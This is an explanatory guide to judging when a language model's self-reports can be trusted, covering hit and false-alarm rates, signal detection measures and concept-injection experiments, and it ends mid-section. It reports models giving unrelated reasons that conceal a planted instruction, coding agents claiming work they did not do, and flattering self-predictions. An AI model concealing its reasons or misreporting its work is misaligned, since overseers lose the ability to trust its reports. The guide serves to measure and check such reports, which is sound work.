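# When to Treat an AI Model's Unreliable Self-Reports as Absent

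## What it means to treat a self-report as absent

A self-report is a statement a large language model makes about its own internal state, such as how confident it is, why it chose an answer, or what it is representing at the moment. An internal state is a fact about the model's processing that readers cannot determine from the visible text. Models produce fluent self-reports whenever someone asks, and experimenters have found some of them to be correct. A company that deploys a model must still decide what to do with each report. If it treats a report as absent, it does not base any action, display to users, or safety argument on it.

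Suppose an operator uses a model to screen insurance claims. One decision looks odd, so the operator asks the model whether anything unusual affected its answer, and the model says no. Suppose also that this model notices such disturbances about one time in five, roughly the rate Lindsey (2025) measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at the best settings in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The operator learns very little from the "no", because a model that misses four disturbances in five will usually say no whether or not something went wrong.

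Three rates make this precise. The hit rate is how often the model reports the state when the state is present. The false alarm rate is how often the model reports the state when it is absent. The base rate is how often the state occurs in the setting where the operator uses the report. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 screened claims.

| | Something unusual affected the answer | Nothing unusual did | Total |
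|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Model says no | 80 | 891 | 971 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here the hit rate is 20 in 100, the false alarm rate is 9 in 900 (1%) and the base rate is 100 in 1,000. Of the 971 claims where the model's reply is no, 80 were disturbed, or about 8%, compared with 10% before the operator asked anything. The operator cannot get any of the three rates from the reply. The hit and false alarm rates come from experiments where the truth is known, and the base rate comes from the deployment, where the truth is often unknown.

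The operator's real figures may well be worse than these. Lindsey used concept injection, which means he added an activation pattern for a known concept to the model's processing. He then compared the model's report with the concept he had injected. He got the one-in-five figure after telling the model that such injections were possible. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is close to the operator's question, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with nothing injected and 42% of trials with an injection. Only 2 of the 50 injection trials suggested any introspection.

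### What self-reports are about

Good evidence for one kind of self-report carries over poorly to another, so it helps to sort them by subject.

Reports of confidence are the easiest to test, since the answer is either right or wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to two model families and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The figures ranked right answers above wrong ones with scores of 0.956 and 0.937, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But rewording the confidence question while keeping the answers fixed flipped between 4% and 9% of the decisions an operator would make using a 0.8 cut-off.

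Models' reports of their reasons are much less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a line in the private reasoning that three open models write before answering. The line was an instruction to leave an obvious item out of a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. When the model left the item out, they asked it why. If the planted reason was mild, the models disclosed it in 14% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. If it expressed hatred for humans, they disclosed it in 1% to 18%. Otherwise, the models typically gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The criterion for disclosure was strict, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

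A report of a present thought describes what the model is representing while it replies. Lindsey's experiments test such reports, but they require access to the model's activations, which most deployers lack. Asking can also disturb the state being reported. *Don't Ask* (2026) finds this effect with numerical ratings that models give of their own mood-like states, and it advises against using any such rating as a measurement until someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

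Goals pose a different difficulty because researchers seldom know a model's goal independently of what it says and does. They can get around this by training a preference into a model and then asking about it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment that did this, with the question asked in a separate context. Accurate reports emerged much later in training than the trained behaviour, so for a long stretch of training the models acted on preferences they could not yet describe accurately.

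The last kind of self-report is a prediction of behaviour, such as "I would not give in to pressure". In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved across nine evaluations and asked the same models to predict the results. Predictions and behaviour were almost uncorrelated (+0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave +0.28. So the modest success came from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Putting "you" in the question did consistently make the answers more flattering.

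### Claims about actions are a separate matter

The statement "I ran the tests and they passed" describes events outside the model's processing, and a log of the model's tool calls can usually show whether the tests ran. Some researchers still call such statements self-reports.

These claims are often false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, and in 80% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

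When a log records which files a model opened, an operator can read it and has no need to estimate how reliable the model's own statement is. The log is the better source. Action logs are least able to directly confirm claims about outcomes, such as a fixed bug, which made up about a third of the claims in the 5,115 agent sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers. But outcomes leave evidence outside the log, so someone can check a bug fix by running the program again.

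Many sentences combine a self-report with a claim that can be checked against a log. If an agent writes that it skipped a file because the file looked irrelevant, a reader can use the log to confirm that it skipped the file. The stated reason is a self-report, and the log has no evidence for or against it.

### From the average to the single report

Most of the published evidence shows that, over many trials, a model reports some state correctly more often than chance. A deployer usually wants to know whether a particular report is true, and even excellent evidence of accuracy over many trials may not answer that question.

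One reason is that individual cases can differ widely from the average. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the model that disclosed its planted reasons 71% of the time overall did so 16% of the time on one question and 99% on another. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which of these a new question resembles. Laboratory averages also come from cases that the experimenter built. Lindsey chose the layer and strength of his injections and reported the settings at which detection worked best, whereas nobody sets the strength of whatever disturbs a model in an insurance office.

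Good and bad self-reports also read alike. Lindsey points out that even in a successful trial, the experiment can confirm only the detection and the name of the concept. The model's added remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be embellishment. One reply can therefore contain both a correct report and a confabulation (a plausible self-report that is not based on the state it describes), with no change of tone between them.

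A poor hit rate also does not mean that every report is false. In the table above, 20 of the 29 "yes" replies are right.

People do this too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Psychologists call such answers confabulation too, and the definition quoted in *Stranger than Fiction* requires that the speaker not intend to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. When the plausible cause happens to be the real one, their answer is correct, even though they haven't observed anything in themselves.

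An experiment by Norman Maier shows how misleading a correct report can be. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and helped them by casually setting one cord swinging. Slightly under a third later credited this hint, which looks like partial self-knowledge. But Maier first showed some subjects a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that cue and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Their answers make it hard to take the correct reports at face value.

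Later work gives a more favorable picture of human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants reported how heavily they had weighed each feature of their options. These reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Human self-knowledge seems to be decent for some questions in some settings and poor for others, which is a reason to set separate rules for each kind of self-report from models too.

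### Four permitted uses

A deployer can allow a self-report one of four uses, and each demands more evidence than the last.

Treating a self-report as absent means not using it at all. The model may still produce the report, and a transcript may still include it, but no one uses it to route cases or displays it as a sign that all is well.

The next option is to use the reports only in pooled statistics. A team tracks the share of "yes" replies over many thousands of conversations, without believing any one of them. With the rates in the table, the model replies "yes" in 2.9% of cases. If disturbances became twice as common, that would rise to 4.8% (20% of 200, plus 1% of 800, in every 1,000), a change that would be easy to see in a large deployment. This works only if the error rates stay constant, because pooling averages out random error but not a shift in the rates themselves. If a new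 version of the model replied "yes" more readily, so that the false alarm rate went from 1% to 3%, the share would climb to 4.7% with no change in the disturbances.

At the next level up, a report can prompt an independent check. When the model says "yes", the team sends the case to a person or to a test that does not rely on the model's word. Fairly weak reports can be useful here, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check. In the table, following up the 29 "yes" replies finds 20 disturbed answers, while checking 29 answers picked at random would find about three. But the team may act only on the "yes". If it stops auditing the claims on which the model said "no", it is also acting on the "no", and 80 disturbed decisions go unexamined. A team short of time can easily make this mistake, because it will look for cases to skip.

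At the highest level of permission, the operator may act on the report alone, for example by blocking a payment, releasing an answer or signing off a safety claim. To justify this, the report must make the reported state probable enough that acting is better than not acting. Whether it does depends on the base rate and the stakes as well as on the model.

Permission to use a self-report applies to a particular kind of report in a particular use, and sometimes to only one of its two possible answers. For example, a deployer could reasonably let low stated confidence trigger a check while ignoring the model's predictions of its own behavior.

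### Absence as a policy

Treating a report as absent does not imply that the model has no access to its states. Whether models have such access is disputed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that two of the main kinds of test fail to establish it, in one case because classifiers that see only the input do as well as the model. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of injection experiments, calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors explain much of the apparent success. By contrast, *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its activations carried clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

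The insurance operator does not need to wait for this argument to be settled. Even if Kulveit is right that the model's processing registered the injection, the model's "no" was still wrong, and the operator has only that answer to go on.

Courts treat polygraph results in a similar way. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that, for examinees with no training in beating the test, the polygraph does better than chance but its errors are not rare. Many courts, especially state courts, nonetheless exclude polygraph evidence under a blanket rule, as *The Limits of the Polygraph* in Issues in Science and Technology describes. A judge can apply that rule while accepting that polygraph results carry some information.

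An operator who follows such a rule and ignores every reply in the table loses the 20 correct warnings along with the 9 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on rates that someone has to measure.

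## Measuring hits and false alarms

To measure hit and false alarm rates, researchers need cases where they know whether the state was present. Ordinary conversations don't provide such cases, because nobody knows what was happening inside the model. With concept injection, the experimenter creates the state, so every trial has a known right answer.

### How concept injection works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google used in much of this research, has 62 layers, each with 5,376 numbers per token. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so adding the right list of numbers pushes the model toward a concept even if the text never mentions it. The procedure in *Emergent Introspective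 Awareness in Large Language Models* has five steps, which later studies mostly follow with small changes.

1. Build the vector. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which leaves roughly what is specific to dust. He made 50 such vectors, for words ranging from "trumpets" to "algorithms".
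2. Choose a layer and a strength. The experimenter multiplies the vector v by a strength α and adds it to the activations h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the depth of the model, with 50 trials for each combination.
3. Ask the question. In the prompt, a researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the answer.
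4. Run control trials. Everything stays the same except that the experimenter adds no vector.
5. Score the answers. Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each reply. A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, answered yes and named the right concept. The yes also had to come before any mention of the concept. A "bread" vector can make a model write about bread whatever the question, and a model that has already written the word could work out from its own text that something is wrong.

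### Results at different strengths

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 control trials, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic released) raised a false alarm. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4.

Other settings failed in different ways. At low strength, the model usually denied detecting anything. At high strength, it wrote mostly about the concept. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger injections often produced garbled text. Some denials mentioned the concept: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection came in a late layer, the model sometimes denied detecting it, wrote the word anyway and then corrected itself.

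This experiment used a stricter standard for hits than for false alarms. Lindsey counted any claim to detect a thought when there was none as a false alarm, but a hit also required the model to name the thought correctly. The 20% hit rate therefore probably understates how often the model was right that something was there.

Of the two things Lindsey could verify, detection has stronger support than naming. He also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 such trials, and only when the vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8. The words it offered, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large Qwen and Llama models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They recorded no false alarms in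 sets of 30 and 50 control trials, but a model that correctly detected an injection often named the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess. An evaluator should therefore score detection and naming separately. A deployer who wants to know only whether something disturbed an answer may be able to use a report whose details are wrong.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can get a perfect hit rate by answering yes to everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgments about faint sights and sounds. The theory separates an observer's ability to tell whether a signal is present from their readiness to say yes.

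The theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence. When the state is absent, the amount varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. When the state is present, the curve sits higher. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the formulas are:

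d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about −1 for 16% and about −2.3 for 1%. The invented insurance figures, 20% hits and 1% false alarms, give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.6. A positive c means that the model is biased toward answering no. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a model that always answers yes has a d′ of 0, since its hit and false alarm rates are both 100%.

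Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a tool. Their accuracy is almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, when cases that need the tool and cases that don't are weighted equally. But one model rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't, so they need opposite corrections. On a test of their own, Dong and colleagues also found that two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. These tests concern actions, not self-reports, but a deployer should expect that a new version of a model may say yes more or less readily than the old one.

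Yes-or-no answers give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. If the model gives graded answers, such as a confidence figure or a probability of "yes", an evaluator can compute both rates at every possible cut-off for yes. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at these cut-offs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a random trial with the state present scores higher than a random trial with it absent, counting ties as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

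The curve can reveal information that the plain answer lacks. Ferrara altered the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked it whether anything had changed. The model gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so the area under the curve for its answers was exactly 0.5. The area for its confidence in those answers was higher, though still weak, at 0.647. The model was less confident when Ferrara had altered its activations.

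The formula for d′ also assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with three models answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the evidence. The curve for right answers was wider than the curve for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. If the same holds for self-reports, a cautious model will get a higher d′ than an equally sensitive bold one. Suppose the curve without the state is 0.6 times as wide as the curve with it. Tightening the criterion until false alarms drop from 16% to 0.6% would add about 0.6 to the calculated d′ without making the model any better at telling the cases apart. A d′ from one pair of rates is therefore an approximation, and comparisons are safest between settings with similar false alarm rates.

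### When a rate is zero

The formula fails when the false alarm rate is zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which Cacioli also uses, adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials, for both injection and control trials. With 10 hits in 50 injection trials and no false alarms in 100 controls, the corrected rates are 20.6% and 0.5%, and d′ is 1.76.

That figure depends heavily on how many controls the experimenter ran. With the same hits and no false alarms, d′ would be 0.87 for 10 controls and 2.47 for 1,000, even though the model is the same. A d′ based on zero false alarms should therefore always come with the number of control trials, especially since the true false-alarm rate could be above zero even if none occur in 100 trials.

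### Why both rates are needed

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, ran injection experiments on open models. They counted a detection as a hit whether or not the model named the concept. One model they tested was the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It reported an injected thought on about 40% of injection trials.

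The base model also reported an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials. Its d′ is about −0.06, so its answers carry essentially no information about whether an injection took place. Someone who saw only its hit rate could wrongly conclude that it detects injections twice as well as Claude Opus 4.1.

The finished chat version of Gemma, by contrast, detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and raised no false alarms. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had traced refusal largely to a single direction in the activations, so they removed that direction and repeated the test. Hits rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

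Macar and colleagues conclude that the chat model had an ability it was not showing. The hit rate supports them, but it is less clear that the model became better at telling injection from no injection. Like Lindsey, they summarize performance as hits minus false alarms, which rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points. That difference depends on the model's criterion (how readily it says yes) as well as its sensitivity. A model with a constant d′ of 1.8 would score 10.8% hits if its false alarm rate were about 1 in 850, and 63.8% hits if its false alarm rate were 7.3%. A change in criterion could therefore account for the whole improvement. Observing zero false alarms in the original chat model is not enough to tell whether sensitivity changed, because the model's corrected d′ would be 1.3 with 100 controls and 2.1 with 1,000.

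The extra hits could be useful to a deployer in either case. But if they came mainly from a shift in the criterion, there may be an easier way to get them than editing the model's activations. A deployer who can see the probability the model gives to "yes" could act on a lower probability and accept more false alarms.

### Training and wording change both rates

The base and chat versions of Gemma differ, so some part of the training between them must matter. To find out which part, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers, its false alarm rate was 11.5 points higher than its hit rate. The next stage was preference training, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favor the one marked as better. After that stage, its hit rate was 9.8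 points higher than its false alarm rate, which had fallen to nearly zero.

They then ran versions of preference training themselves. Hits exceeded false alarms by 14.4 points when the pairs were marked correctly and by 0.6 points when they were marked randomly. When every pair was reversed, false alarms exceeded hits by 21.8 points. Leaving out any one subject area, such as mathematics or safety, made little difference, so the model doesn't seem to need training on introspection. The effect appears to come from comparing better and worse answers, although nobody has explained why.

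Another of their experiments shows how a hit rate alone can make bad training look good. They trained five chat models to prefer answers that affirm having internal states, or some functional equivalent of them. Hits generally rose and false alarms stayed near zero. They also trained the models to prefer an emotional style, full of surprise and delight. This too raised the rate of detection claims on injection trials, but false alarms also rose sharply.

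The wording of the question also affects hits and false alarms. Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma and on the much larger Qwen3-235B. Three produced moderate hit rates with no false alarms: the original, one that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and one that urged caution and claimed that only 20% of trials had injections. Two others gave fewer hits and more false alarms. One hinted at what an injection might feel like. The other resembled the insurance operator's question and just asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

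Even a number in the prompt can cause false alarms. The researchers labeled their trials 1 to 10 and found no false alarms in that range. But when they labeled a trial "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

### When a denial hides a signal

A low hit rate can mean that the model has no information about the state, or that it has the information but doesn't report it. The Qwen experiment by Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues helps distinguish these cases.

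The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, then stopped the injection and asked about it. The model could not be reacting to an ongoing disturbance, and because the exchange was prewritten, it had produced no odd text that could reveal the injection. Any correct answer had to rely on what remained in its stored activations from that exchange.

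The team measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than collecting written answers. In a post about the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that this method detects changes of a tenth of a percent, which would otherwise take thousands of sampled answers to see. The percentages below are therefore probabilities averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

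With the bare question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, which gives a d′ of about 2.15. Unequal bell curves could explain only a small part of this increase, since the false alarm rate barely changed.

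The prompt seems to affect how much of the injection's signal reaches the model's answer. Across the prompts the researchers tried, the signal appeared at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. The document could not have helped if the model had carried no trace of the injection, and if it had only made the model more willing to say yes, the hit and false-alarm rates would have risen together and d′ would have stayed the same.

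The table gives sensitivity and criterion for the Gemma experiments of Macar and colleagues and the Qwen experiment, calculated from the reported rates.

| Model and setting | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma base model | 40% | 42.3% | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Gemma chat model, strength 2, if 100 controls | 10.8% | 0% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Gemma chat model, strength 2, if 1,000 controls | 10.8% | 0% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
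| Gemma chat model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, bare question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Qwen, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

Other researchers have seen the same loss. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their models' middle layers to between 10 and 1,000 times its level in controls, but later layers suppressed this increase. Ferrara asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. Yet simple classifiers that read the activations of two of these models distinguished altered from unaltered runs with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. One model reached a d′ of 5.15 after Ferrara trained it for the task, so the test could detect the ability.

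A flat "no" from a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information. It is worth trying a few other prompts, asking for a numerical confidence rating and, where the provider shows it, checking the probability of "yes". But a prompt that works on one model can make another much less accurate. The document that helped Qwen raised the false alarm rate of Llama 3.3 70B to 97% and cut its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt also doesn't seem to need an accurate explanation to help. The best of the 24 prompts for the Qwen model, with 84% accuracy, asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added a page of meaningless Latin filler.

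### A minimum test

A deployer who can't inject concepts can run the same kind of test on any state that someone can establish in another way, such as whether an answer is wrong or whether a planted instruction changed it. The test needs trials with the state, trials without it, and the question exactly as the deployed system will ask it.

Trials without the state should otherwise look like trials with it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran injection experiments on six models that take images as well as text. One of them, InternVL3.5-8B, claimed to detect an injected thought in 150 of 151 trials with no injection, often naming something it associated with the picture, such as "ripe" for an apple. When the picture was plain gray instead, it raised no false alarms. The injection trials also used the gray picture, and the model reported a thought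 in 8.7% of them. An experimenter who had used only gray pictures as controls might have credited the model with a modest ability to detect injections. The insurance operator's controls should be real claims of the usual length and difficulty, not a few short, clean examples.

Evaluators should publish the counts behind both rates and an interval around each. Ten hits in 50 trials is a rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Intervals for d′ are wide too. In a simulation, Ferrara found that 32 items give an interval about 1.2 units across, wide enough that it would be hard to tell a useless report from a fairly good one. If the true rates are 20% and 1%, then 50 trials with the state and 100 without it estimate d′ to within about 0.8. Ten times as many of each would narrow that to about 0.3. Rare false alarms cause most of the uncertainty, so adding trials without the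 state usually narrows the interval more than adding trials with it.

An evaluator who picks the best layer, strength, prompt or cut-off after looking at the results should measure the final rates on new cases. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose their settings for Gemma using 50 concepts, on which the model correctly reported 38% of injections. On 100 new concepts, it correctly reported 33%. The drop is small, but it would probably be larger with more settings to choose from and fewer trials of each.

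An evaluator should try several paraphrases of the question and report the worst result along with the best. With the standard prompt, Gemma raised one false alarm in 151 trials without an injection, but with a paraphrase, it claimed to detect an injected thought on 93% of the pictures of objects. If the rates vary this much, the deployer has to keep the wording constant in the product and test again whenever someone edits it.

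Each type of state needs its own hit and false-alarm rates. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected 500 concepts at strength 4 an average of 38.2% of the time, but it never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time. Gemma did well with vivid, concrete words such as "garlic" and "thunderstorms" and never detected "irony" or "mirrors". Claude Opus 4.1 was best at abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a list of easy and hard cases from one model may be wrong for another. An insurance operator might keep separate counts for answers changed by a planted instruction, answers changed by an irrelevant detail in the claim, and answers that were simply wrong. If one of these categories has too few cases to give a usable interval, the operator has not yet measured that kind of report, whatever the overall average is.

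## Checking that a report depends on the internal state

A model can do well on a test of its self-reports even if the reports do not depend on the state they describe. Suppose the insurance operator tests the model by planting hidden instructions in some claims. The planted text makes those claims longer, and the model answers "yes, something unusual affected my answer" whenever a claim is long. The test therefore shows a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. In real use, the disturbance may be a misleading date in a short claim, and the model answers no, while long but ordinary claims set off false alarms. The measured rates were right for the test, but they relied on a link between length and disturbance that existed only in the test.

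An operator who realizes that length could be a cue can make the two sets of claims equally long. Nobody can anticipate every such cue, so researchers have looked for controls that show what a correct report depends on.

### Criteria for introspection

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a self-report must meet before it counts as introspection.

1. Accuracy. The report is true.
2. Grounding. The report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. The model that responds to length fails here.
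3. Internality. The state influences the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation. Before answering, the model represents the fact that it is in the state. Simply writing the injected word is not enough.

Concept injection lets an experimenter test accuracy, grounding and internality fairly directly. Evidence for metacognitive representation is mostly indirect.

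Singh and colleagues set two stricter conditions. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing was altered". Using hidden states (the activations inside the model) is not enough, because a model uses them for everything, including tasks that don't require introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

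They also describe how a report could be reliable without any self-monitoring. Suppose injection increases the size of the activations, called their norm. A simple rule could then print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold. The sentence would usually be true, and the alteration would have caused it. To detect such a rule, an experimenter would need to test injections that leave the norm unchanged and cases where the norm is high without an injection.

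The insurance operator could use that rule if they knew when it fails. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) offers a definition that is more practical for them: a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. An operator can apply this by comparing the reliability of the model's self-reports with that of the other methods available to them.

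### Unrelated yes-or-no questions

Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" (the raw scores it converts into probabilities). Without an injection, the gap was −3.96, strongly favoring "no". They counted any upward shift from that level as a detection. By this measure, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at the earliest layer.

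They then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the gap rose by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so introspection isn't needed to explain the rise. The 97.3% also isn't a rate of "yes" answers. A rise of 3.19 from −3.96 leaves the gap at −0.77, so on average the model still leaned toward no.

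Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found that injection did not make it say yes to unrelated questions. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can hide a shift, because a model that is very sure the Earth isn't flat can move a long way toward yes and still say no. Sridharan therefore compared the shifts themselves in 14 open models. On average, injection moved the detection question only 0.013 further toward yes than the factual questions (95% interval −0.14 to 0.16). Individual models ranged from +4.14 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen to −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

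When Sridharan used questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round, injection tended to push the answers toward no. Injection seems to lower a model's confidence in whatever answer it would otherwise have given. If that answer is a confident no, the drop in confidence looks like detection.

Very large models do better on this control. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B twenty unrelated questions under injection, with 750 trials per question. On most of the questions, each model said yes less than 1% of the time. Injection raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers for the detection question, but mostly left it the same or lowered it for the unrelated questions, so a general drift toward yes can't explain the difference.

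Questions that resemble the detection question are a harder test. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether a different model had received an injection, Qwen had no evidence, yet at many layers it said yes about as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. Its detection rate at layer 30 averaged 53.9%, well above its rates on the hands and cow questions, so some real detection probably remains. But many of its "yes" answers may occur because disrupted processing makes it more willing to accept strange claims.

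Even this comparison was hard to interpret, because the prompt about the other model was longer than the one about Qwen. At some layers, Qwen reported far more injections in itself than in the other model, and Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in that reading when longer prompts about Qwen itself lowered the rate of reported injections about as much as asking about the other model had.

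Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-bias by asking questions that have no "yes" answer. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one and asked the model which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The researchers rotated the injection through every position, so a preference for one position could not produce these scores.

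So the same small model that showed no real detection on the yes-or-no question had usable information about where the disturbance was. This is good evidence of grounding but weaker evidence of metacognition, since a rule based on the norm might also pass. The small model also did better than chance only for injections in early layers, whereas Claude did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through, so the two may not be the same ability.

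### Predicting the answer from the input

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had shown models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. The sentences described everyday acts, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. After seeing enough examples, the models could label new sentences with accuracy well above chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models monitor their activations.

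Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the same task, using only the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it in context. The classifiers matched or beat the models. They also created arbitrary labels that still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. On these labels, the models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

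Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs. The model read a prompt containing a false claim, such as that France's capital is Rome, and had to rate on a three-level scale how strongly its activations favored the answer it had learned and how strongly they favored the false one. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the two names (here, "France" and "Rome") scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, while the classifier scored 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up on simple properties such as how common a name is.

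These results show that a model could have achieved its score without privileged access, and that an outsider could do as well with very little effort, but they don't prove that the models lack such access.

### Anomalies caused by the prompt

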